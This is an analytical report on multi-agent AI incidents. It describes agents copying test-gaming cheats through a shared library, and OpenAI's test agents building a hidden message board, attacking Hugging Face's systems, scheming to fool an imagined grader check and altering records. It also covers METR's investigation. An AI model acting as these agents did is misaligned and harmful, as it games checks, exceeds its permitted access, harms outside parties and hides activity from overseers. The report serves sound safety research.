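METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a message board on which OpenAI's test agents coordinated an attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to tell whether the board led agents to cheat.

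Sorting matters less in DeepMind's case, because all 100 agents ran on one model and shared a library. But they also faced the same grader and the same shrinking supply of problems, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) would call environmental confounding. Copying is still the most likely explanation for most of the cheating, because the sources describe no cheating in the first 57 minutes, and agents wrote the method into their own reference files after studying the fakes. But nobody can say how many of the 14 would have found the flaw by themselves as honest work became harder.

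An experimenter can find out whether seeing a cheat leads agents to cheat by choosing at random which agents see one. In the example above, a coin toss would put equal shares of prone agents in the exposed and unexposed groups. If exposure had no effect, both groups would cheat 35% of the time, so a lasting difference between large groups would have to come from the exposure.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) describes an experiment with 420 teams of three agents and seven models. Each agent had its own coding task, with one test that no honest solution could pass. A scripted teammate then admitted to cheating, said it had reported the faulty test, or stayed silent. The agents cheated 66.2% of the time after the admission, 55.7% after the honest report and 62.9% after silence.

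The averages moved little partly because several models behaved almost the same way whatever the teammate did. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always did. Most GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written the cheat before the teammate posted anything. DeepSeek agents varied more, cheating 98.3% of the time after the teammate's admission, 45.0% after the honest report and 78.3% when the teammate stayed silent.

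### What one accepted cheat does

The effects were much larger when agents could read a teammate's working code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments, each with its design and predictions filed before it ran. They cover six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. About 80% of these agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

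Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing special code for the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents in a team could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

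Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. But the 94% and 4% figures appear to come from live teams, where teammates' choices determined who saw a cheat. If agents are more prone to cheat on some problems than others, agents working on those problems would both see more cheats and cheat more often, regardless of what they saw.

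A later experiment avoided this by setting the number of accepted cheats in each agent's record.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate by 41 to 77 percentage points, which is strong evidence of contagion. For gpt-5.6-luna, the increase was 52 points, less than the 90 points suggested by the live-team results. Claude Opus 5.5 again never cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

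Agents that saw no cheats still cheated at a rate of 44%, probably because one sentence in the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. In the live teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. The designer's wording did much to cause this cheating, which Vaid calls spontaneous.

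A teammate's accepted cheat shows other agents both that a method works and that the system tolerates it. Seeing the method alone has some effect: an anonymous snippet containing the cheat raised the cheating rate among lone agents from 7% to 20%. Attributing the snippet to an accepted teammate did not raise the rate further, which counts against the view that permission is what matters. But agents shown an accepted record often cited the acceptance as their reason, and a note that the test was faulty cut copying by gpt-4.1 from 86% to 44%, even though the method was still visible.

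### Rejection, memory and new tasks

Rejecting a cheat reduces copying, but the method that worked stays visible in the record. Most agents still copied a cheat marked as rejected. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised its author, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw those cheats also cheated. This experiment had no comparison group that saw a record without cheats, so it is unclear how much of the 34% was due to seeing them. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

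Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later work. When agents that had seen one on their first problem received a new problem and an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% if the predecessor had seen a cheat and 32% if it had not, so most of the effect disappeared without the conversation history.

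Regular restarts may therefore limit the habit, as long as agents don't save the method. Prover-theta, however, recorded the flaw in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs.

### Networks of 256 agents

To see how far cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, but not whether it had been accepted or rejected. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the other 191 were ordinary agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

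Similar agents could not cluster here, because Vaid chose the links and every ordinary agent ran on the same model. Shared circumstances still contributed to the cheating. On the first problem, with no warnings, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. At most 6 of the 191 ordinary agents, or about 3%, could have seen the planted cheat by then, so most of these early cheats were not copies of it. Three rounds later, 30% of agents cheated.

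A follow-up experiment found one likely cause. After seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, even though they had not seen anyone cheat. No agents cheated when the record was empty. Seeing honest teammates fail can therefore start an outbreak of cheating, which then grows as agents copy each other.

This also means the 2% is too low a baseline for the first problem. It is probably an average that includes networks where honest agents posted warnings and networks that worked on a second problem. None of the 3,055 agents on that second problem, a third of the total, cheated, so the evidence that cheating spread through networks comes from a single programming problem.

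### Why hard problems favour cheating

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, offer a formula that may explain why the DeepMind outbreak came late in the run. They trained small models to cheat on programming tests and used their code as examples for other models. While cheats are rare, their share of the passing solutions is multiplied at each step by about

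R = kθ/u,

where k is the number of earlier solutions that an agent reads, θ is the chance that it cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and u is its chance of passing when it sees none. Cheats die out if R is below 1 and multiply if it is above 1.

Suppose each agent reads five solutions and has a 10% chance of copying a single cheat. R is then 0.5/0.8 = 0.63 on easy problems that agents pass 80% of the time, and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 on hard problems that they pass 20% of the time. R is lower on easy problems because there are more honest solutions, so agents read each cheat less often.

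Hu and colleagues saw this happen in chains of agents that each learned from the one before. On hard problems, one type of cheating became more common along chains of agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model DeepMind used, even after the first agent to cheat had left. DeepMind's agents had already solved 37 problems when the outbreak began, so honest solutions were probably becoming scarce. Locking problems would have added to the pressure, but the formula does not cover it.

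Cheating can also bring an agent more work. In another test, several coordinating agents gave more tasks to the cheating coder than to an honest version of the same model, apparently because the cheating coder had a better pass record.

When given ten examples of one kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 less than 1%. Vaid, by contrast, found that a newer Claude model never cheated and that every OpenAI model tested did. An operator therefore can't assume that one developer's models are safer in every setting.

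### What the shared library did

The cheating spread quickly because the library made each accepted file available to all 100 agents without anyone sending it. The number of cheating agents grew from one to 14 in 27 minutes, doubling about every seven minutes. This corresponds to a b of about 6 per hour in the logistic equation, roughly a hundred times the rate at which capabilities spread through Moltbook's posts. The comparison is rough because several agents can learn from one file at once and the outbreak stopped when the problems ran out. An organiser who checked the run once an hour could easily have missed the whole outbreak.

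The cheat passed between agents almost unchanged, because they read the original file instead of a summary. They could also tell that the grader had accepted the file, because it was in the library. Nothing there marked the proof as fake, so agents browsing for good technique found fraud instead. The library held only submissions that had passed, which excluded honest agents' failed attempts and objections. Prover-beta sent its first warning to three agents, but every agent had access to the fakes.

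A cheat can spread without being copied exactly. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so an auditor searching for duplicated text would have missed the connection. In some of Hu and colleagues' chains, justifications for the cheats also became more frequent and more persuasive as the cheats spread.

Ozer and colleagues found that agents also picked up justifications for cheating from chat messages. After the scripted teammate said that everyone cheats, 13.7% of cheating agents described the practice as normal in their own words, compared with 3.4% when the teammate said nothing. Some called it "the team norm", although only one teammate had mentioned it.

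The library helped greatly with the later audit because it preserved the accepted files, which let the researchers recheck the proofs. The agents' messages and journals showed how some had learned the method and why they used it. The Next Web argues that cutting off communication would have ruled out this audit without preventing the cheating. It is right about the audit, but Vaid's experiments suggest that fewer agents would have cheated if they had not seen one another's accepted work.

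A library of submissions does not record who read them. To be sure that the 62 agents classed as unaware really were, an auditor would need a log of every file each agent opened. Without that log, an agent that saw a fake but never mentioned it would look the same as one that never saw it.

### Powers that would have helped the whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can sometimes reduce cheating just by speaking early. Vaid tested records with six teammates, one of whom had cheated, where nothing marked the cheat as accepted. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

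DeepMind's whistleblowers were in the weaker position, because the grader accepted each fake before anyone could object. The power to freeze a disputed proof until an independent check was complete would probably have helped them most. Prover-rho already had a test that demonstrated the flaw, so it could have supported a challenge with evidence. Software could have verified that evidence in minutes, whereas a person reading the feedback channel might have been too slow.

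Reversing an acceptance should also reopen the problem. This would have removed the reward for cheating and given hesitant agents a reason to keep working honestly. Vaid's audit result suggests that reversal reduces copying but is far from stopping it, so the library should probably hide fakes as well as mark them.

The power to punish looks less promising. DeepMind's researchers call for graduated sanctions, an idea from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) adapts the idea to shared knowledge bases for agents, with penalties that rise from warnings to bans. It notes that an agent without memory can't learn from a penalty, so penalties can only contain such an agent, for example by limiting how often it can act.

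Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared prevention with punishment in a simulated town of ten agents. When software blocked harmful actions in advance, there were no crimes. When it penalised offenders afterwards, they reoffended, typically within one simulated hour in one study, and some attacked the agents that had reported them. With a shared record, 92% of complaints were proved, compared with 42% with witnesses alone.

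The researchers had designed the protection system they were testing, and one agent, instructed to provoke conflict, committed most of the crimes. The results may therefore understate how well punishment works. But *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found that letting agents punish one another slightly reduced cooperation. Punishing another agent also leaves the punisher worse off, as *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) points out, so each agent may prefer that others do it. In DeepMind's contest, agents that investigated fakes had less time to work on proofs.

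Cheating agents could also misuse any power to challenge, for instance by disputing genuine proofs. Even reviewers acting in good faith sometimes reject genuine work. Hu and colleagues' AI verifiers blocked most cheats but also rejected some real solutions. The outcome of a dispute also depends on who decides it. In one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' experiments, a dishonest host upheld all 55 false reports against innocent agents and none of 42 complaints against its own. A frozen proof should therefore come with its evidence, so that other agents and outsiders can repeat the check.

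These powers are useful only if some agents are willing to use them. In the agent teams that Ozer and colleagues tested, the Claude models mentioned a teammate's admitted cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, and the other models did so in at most 20%. Telling agents that a human auditor reviewed the chat made no significant difference. An operator who runs every agent on the same model may therefore get almost universal reporting or very little. The operator can find out which by staging a case of cheating before the real work begins.

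## The message board that OpenAI's test agents built

Google DeepMind gave its research agents a bulletin board and a shared library. OpenAI meant its test agents to work in isolation, but in July 2026 the agents found a shared store they could all write to and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their account is detailed, but some activity is missing and agents had altered a few of the records.

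The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task specifies a flaw in a piece of software, and the agent must use that flaw to obtain a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, which left many agents with a task they could not complete as instructed.

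METR and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give the following sequence of events, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI rebuilds the service, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
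| 8 July, 23:00 | A stuck agent starts the main message board |
| 9 July, morning | A second agent takes over its notes and begins to assign work |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
| 12 July, 01:30 | The leading coordinators and many other agents stop running |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
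| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents and says so publicly |

### How quickly the board grew

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed signs of other agents in the store, and posted a short request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, and did not realise that others had followed its example. Its reasoning was partly right, because other agents had started a less popular board about five hours earlier.

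Growth from one agent to 53 in three hours means doubling about every 31 minutes, or a b of about 1.3 per hour in the logistic equation. This is roughly twenty times the rate at which capabilities spread through Moltbook's posts, and a fifth of the rate at which cheating spread among DeepMind's agents. Growth then slowed sharply. With K = 1,200, the equation predicts more than 800 agents after six hours, but there were 76.

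K was probably much smaller at first, because only agents that were already running and searching the store could find the board. Many more joined on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched new batches. The population's growth rate therefore depended heavily on OpenAI's launch schedule.

The attack spread among agents that were already using the board. On 10 July some began trying to get into Hugging Face's systems, while most carried on with other work. Early on 11 July one agent obtained data, and another repeated the result and posted it. Participation among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%, though some took part only briefly. The 700 participants were only 58% of all the agents that ever used the board, presumably because many of the others had finished before the attack began.

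### Coordinators, recruiters and volunteers

About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. METR calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE10841 gave it its notes, and PHASEONE[big] began to divide up the work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July, when other agents were leading the attack.

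Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to other agents. METR traced 30 agents chosen at random and found that 9 had received work that led back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%, but the result suggests that subdelegation extended one agent's influence well beyond the assignments it wrote itself.

This is better evidence of a hierarchy than the chains of dependence in Dochkina's experiment, because agents gave one another work and acted on it. The hierarchy was still loose, because PHASEONE[big] could not punish an agent that ignored it and most assignments came from elsewhere. PHASEONE[big]'s advantages were a large budget and good notes.

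PHASEONE[big] also made some long-running agents recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but could reveal something about the grading to the others. One agent, KAM1196A, agreed and then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds, and KAM1196A appears to have gone ahead. EARLY[big] agreed although it still had a very large budget, reasoning that its prospects were probably close to zero.

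However, the agent that first proposed a particular kind of experiment cancelled its own shortly before finishing, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the other agents.

METR noticed little free-riding, and agents seldom asked for anything in return. In Ilami and Heydari's public-goods game, by contrast, agents contributed less when they could see one another. OpenAI's agents ran on much more capable models and may have recognised the value of shared work. Many also had little to lose by contributing, because they believed they had already failed.

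Agents used the board to share failures as well as successes. One volunteer agent announced a risky experiment on its own machine, promised to report back and then went silent. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. DeepMind's library had no comparable record of failures.

### Mailboxes, vetoes and signatures

Agents began nearly all their messages with the letters "zz", which put the messages at the top of the list. PHASEONE10841 may have taken the idea from an unrelated entry that started the same way. An early accident could have set a convention for more than a thousand agents, much as a few chance matches can decide which name the agents settle on in a small naming game.

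The agents took longer to adopt mailboxes. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a place where others could leave it messages and announced it on the board, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, agent 23619E had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too long to read conveniently. It invited others to post in its inbox, and a few minutes later it tried to leave a message in another agent's inbox, which did not exist yet.

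The colleague first wrote to 23619E's inbox about five hours after that. About three hours later, another agent set up an inbox, and a reader copied the pattern within minutes. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

A mailbox is useful only if other agents check it or write to it, so it is not surprising that the first one failed. Unlike a letter in the naming game, a mailbox is something every agent has the same reason to want when the list is long, which helps explain why two agents invented it. Only the name was arbitrary, and the agents never fully agreed on it, with some using "inbox" and others "mailbox".

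Agents also developed words such as HOLD, VETO, GO and owner to avoid interfering with one another. In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

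Another agent announced that it would go ahead with a risky plan unless somebody vetoed it within about 40 seconds. Agents read the board when they choose to, so such a short silence is little evidence that they agree. If an agent checks at random times, on average every ten minutes, the chance that it looks within 40 seconds is 1 − e^(−40/600), or about 6%. Even if ten such agents would object, the chance that at least one sees the plan in time is only 49%, and it would still have to write its veto.

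These conventions were not enforced rules. An agent quoted by OpenAI complained that another had ignored its group's requests to pause. The conventions could also give an agent authority it should not have had. One agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to act on an outside company's systems. Another then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission, although it came from a peer.

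On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted response. Agents then began to sign messages with cryptographic keys. The first key appeared at 07:33, and by 09:51 there were 19. Signing spread much faster than mailboxes had, probably because a leading coordinator introduced it and announced that future go-aheads would need a signature.

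By the end of the day, the 19 agents had signed 429 messages. A valid signature did not give an agent the right to issue orders. METR also found an agent that acted on a message because it looked signed, without checking the signature. When agents don't check, an impostor can be more convincing with a fake signature than with none.

### A false belief about the grading

Within hours of starting the board, agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so submitting it would have earned full marks. But the agents believed that the grader would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They spent days trying to get past this imaginary check, and OpenAI says the work did not improve their scores.

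The belief was reasonable, because the published description of ExploitGym includes such a check and the agents' instructions said that other approaches would fail. The agents reported the description accurately but wrongly assumed that OpenAI had implemented the check. PHASEONE10841 passed the belief to PHASEONE[big] as fact, describing the grader as "STRICT_CAUSAL". Agents used the word "poisoned" for any agent that had already seen its flag, and warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

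In the fidelity formula, f was close to 1 because later agents could read the same short claim that earlier ones had posted. Projects based on that claim made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack began. The attack grew out of the same work, because agents hoped to find information about the grader at Hugging Face.

The agents did correct some other mistakes. When their machines restarted unexpectedly, one theory was that memory had run short, but agents dropped it after others reported restarts without any shortage. They also rejected a forecast of the next wave of restarts when it proved wrong. Several agents brought their plans forward because of a similar forecast before it failed, so even errors that the group could test did some harm.

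The belief about grading was much harder to test because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others whether it had passed. Agents tried to learn about the grader from others that were about to finish, and they discovered part of the command that started it. They had confirmed that the flag was correct, but METR does not report that they ever learned whether it was enough for a submission to pass.

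Correcting the belief would have made the agents less dangerous but no more honest. They would probably have submitted their flags, received false high scores and had little reason to attack anybody. Unlike the DeepMind agents that dismissed a similar warning as a bluff, OpenAI's agents took theirs seriously and tried to fake the evidence. The threat of a check did not keep either group to the task as instructed.

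### After the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. All eleven agents that METR identified as leading coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning. The previous afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board had concerned the attack. After these stoppages, attack activity fell considerably, a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

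When a large share of two batches of agents stopped together, the attack lost many ordinary members as well as leaders, so its decline does not show that it depended on its leaders. The attack had also produced little useful information about the grader, which METR thinks contributed to the decline. PHASEONE[big] seems to have stopped prioritising the attack even before the mass stop, when the agents it had assigned found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and their own tasks.

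Activity per remaining agent would be a better measure, because if each one had stayed as active as before, the fall would reflect only the smaller population. A proper test would stop only the coordinators in one group and the same number of randomly chosen agents in another, much like Dochkina's removal tests.

The surviving agents reorganised. By 13 July a different agent, CDA23, had become an important coordinator, and by then many agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. The old messages were still on the board, so newcomers did not have to start again. Later agents rediscovered the board and adopted signing from its earlier users. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on a different research model used material that earlier agents had left. Qi and colleagues' shared store also kept earlier material available to newcomers.

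Deleting the messages did not stop the agents from communicating for long either. OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, and new agents began communicating again about a day later. The research model had trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed, so it may have learned to look for such channels. In Ashby's terms, OpenAI had cleared the shared files but left the rest of x, including the model and the impossible tasks, largely unchanged.

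The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that repeated clean-ups could favour the most persistent groups, much as natural selection would. One rebuilt board is weak evidence for this, because the agents that rebuilt it faced the same obstacles as their predecessors and might have arrived at the same solution for that reason alone.

### What the agents wanted from the attack

METR used an AI system to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning. These agents had joined the attack during the busiest hour, and many gave several reasons. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications closely.

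| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software in their task | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

*Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that the organisations involved describe the agents' motive differently. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were looking for solutions, while METR emphasises their interest in the grader. OpenAI's technical report says they were looking for solutions, but OpenAI's shorter account adds that most already had the correct flag and were worried about the grading.

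These accounts are largely compatible. According to METR's analysis, about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers but not their reasoning, so it had less evidence about why they sought the data.

### Why they worked together

Task difficulty explains which agents looked for help. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part, though they had more time to find the board. But task difficulty does not explain why agents helped one another, because a stuck agent could have given up or cheated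 alone.

OpenAI's test agents may have needed very little encouragement to coordinate. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that a single configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. However, none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board. This is consistent with the idea that agents look for others mainly when they lack something.

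OpenAI attributes much of the cooperation to training. It teaches its models to delegate work and exchange messages through an approved tool, and it believes they extended this habit to improvised channels. In one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Training also rewarded some of this behaviour.

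The explanation is plausible, but a trend within one run can't separate the effect of training the model to collaborate from the effects of everything else it was learning. A similar model without that training would be a useful comparison. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated with other agents across separate test runs, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI. Anthropic probably trains its models to work with subagents too, so the cause remains unclear.

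*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced parts of the incident, including with GLM 5.2, a model from another developer. Given an impossible task and a board that already held other agents' findings, GLM 5.2 also tried to obtain the solutions. An agent therefore does not need OpenAI's particular training to use such a board once it exists. The test provides less evidence about why agents would build a board or sacrifice their own tasks for it.

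Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so they also had much in common before they communicated. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to follow, and suggests that their similar models and tasks gave them enough shared context. This would have helped fidelity. Their similarity also means that agents could reach the same idea separately, as they did with the mailbox and the board itself, so some ideas that seem to have spread between agents may have been discovered independently.

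The Cooperative AI Foundation draws the wider lesson that if one copy of a model misbehaves in a certain situation, others in the same situation are likely to do so too, even if they share no hidden goal. An operator that runs thousands of copies in one environment therefore can't treat their failures as independent.

Agents also influenced one another by example, although it is hard to say how much. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Participation rose from 20% to over 90% after a success, which gave the others an example to copy and a better chance of gaining something. Few of the agents in METR's sample cited peers or assignments as reasons, but agents may not mention everything that affects them. Vaid's experiments on contagious cheating make some effect likely, but they can't show how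 large it was here, because the agents that found the board were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Swarm or tribe

Morris (2026) argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that the agents behaved more like a human tribe than a swarm. Members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as ants do, while members of a tribe imitate peers, follow those with prestige, make sacrifices for the group and maintain institutions that outlast individual members. Morris thinks the agents developed these behaviours in the same order as early humans, but far more quickly.

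The comparison covers some things that "swarm" misses. The agents could read messages from the whole group, handed notes to their successors and kept using conventions after the agents that introduced them were gone. It also has weaknesses. METR did not measure prestige, and agents may have followed PHASEONE[big] because it had useful information. Agents were already volunteering for self-destructive experiments on 9 July, before mailboxes were widely used, so events may not have happened in the order Morris describes.

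Morris also compares the agents' interest in changing their records to a community's concern for its reputation, but METR found that the agents were trying to fool an automated grader and rarely thought about deceiving people. The model had learned from human writing and been trained to collaborate, so familiar social patterns are less surprising than they would be in a system that had invented them from nothing, as humans once did.

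### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", naming impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages that drew agents away from their goals. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) objects that none of these is unusual. Even if each is common, the combination could still be rare.

The better objection is that agents used unauthorised message boards more than once, although an attack on this scale may have been exceptional. OpenAI's agents had already built a board in May and June, and collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a small public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to collusion.wiki, these were probably a separate group working on web-search tasks. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune in *OpenAI agents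 passed secret notes for months* (2026) that he was "not so surprised", because companies increasingly design agents to collaborate.

OpenAI and METR agree on most of the facts but give different impressions of how restrained the agents were. OpenAI quotes agents that called the attack unethical and refused to join. It also describes one that proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, asked the group for consent and was vetoed. METR reports the same veto but found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Even in this case, the objection stopped the email but not the wider attack.

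Across about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Some of DeepMind's agents did complain to the organisers, but they had a feedback channel and an explicit rule against cheating. Some of OpenAI's agents reasoned that they had nobody to tell. The models also differed, so it isn't clear how much a reporting channel would have helped.

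*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI's report for including almost none of the agents' own reasoning. That criticism is fair of the technical report, which mostly describes the technical events and OpenAI's response. But the shorter account quotes the agents, and several of the passages show how they talked themselves into continuing.

The agents in the incident ran without the instructions and safeguards that surround OpenAI's commercial products. To test how much this had contributed, OpenAI added the ChatGPT system prompt and the software that normally runs the model. The agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym then fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. This suggests that the operator's choices matter a great deal even when the model stays the same. But OpenAI did not measure whether agents would still look for one another, so the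 result does not show that the same changes would have prevented the message board.

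## How outside investigators reconstructed the message board

Much of what the public knows about the message board comes from three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them under contract. They had to establish whether the records were complete, whether agents had altered them, which agent did what, and why. They could measure completeness quite well, but to explain the agents' behaviour they relied on AI analysts they did not fully trust.

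### Three people and 1.2 million entries

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the board's 1.2 million entries and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Most entries were fragments of files, because each entry could hold only a short text. The reassembled entries came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. METR decoded 4,489 of the files but inspected far fewer.

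Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read three million tokens, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take almost a century of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the model for free, and METR estimates that its usage was worth about $400,000. OpenAI also raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, enough in principle to process those 1,300 transcripts once in ten minutes.

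The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to ask for each dataset and rely on OpenAI's description of how the company had put it together.

### How the choice of transcripts affected the findings

During its first two visits, which ended on 6 August, METR worked with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had been in contact with the main board, whatever they did there. The two sets overlap, so the total is about 1,300.

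Transcripts chosen for signs of intrusion can show how the intrusion worked, but not how common it was. Suppose 1,000 agents use a board and 600 of them join an attack. A search for traces of the attack will return mostly those 600 and miss many of the agents that refused or did other work, so an investigator could easily conclude that the board existed for the attack.

Choosing agents by their contact with the board allowed METR to estimate what share of the board's users joined the attack and to trace what they had been working on before it. But this larger set still leaves out the many test agents that had no contact with the board, so the investigators couldn't compare agents that found the board with agents that did not. That comparison would have helped to separate the board's influence from the agents' existing inclination to cheat.

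### Tracing random messages

METR discovered how incomplete the first set was by picking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. It traced only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, though a more detailed search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then tried about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for missed matches, the first set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

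This result seems to have improved the investigation. On 3 August the team had proposed collecting much broader data, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the data it had already shared because the rest would take too long to collect. After the test confirmed the gap, OpenAI assembled the larger dataset and invited the investigators back.

The investigators repeated the test on 100 random messages from the full collection, excluding files. An analysing agent found the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages. It matched each of six more to a particular agent without finding the action, and could not place the last one. So about 99% of the messages seem to have come from agents in the dataset, and the transcripts recorded about 93% of them being written.

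The sample is small but informative. If a share q of all messages came from agents outside the dataset, the chance of drawing at most one such message in 100 would be

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰ + 100q(1 − q)⁹⁹.

For q = 5%, this is only 3.7%. The result therefore supports an estimate of over 95%, although one sample of this size doesn't quite justify METR's phrase "well over 95%". The share of activity that the transcripts recorded is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 86% to 97%.

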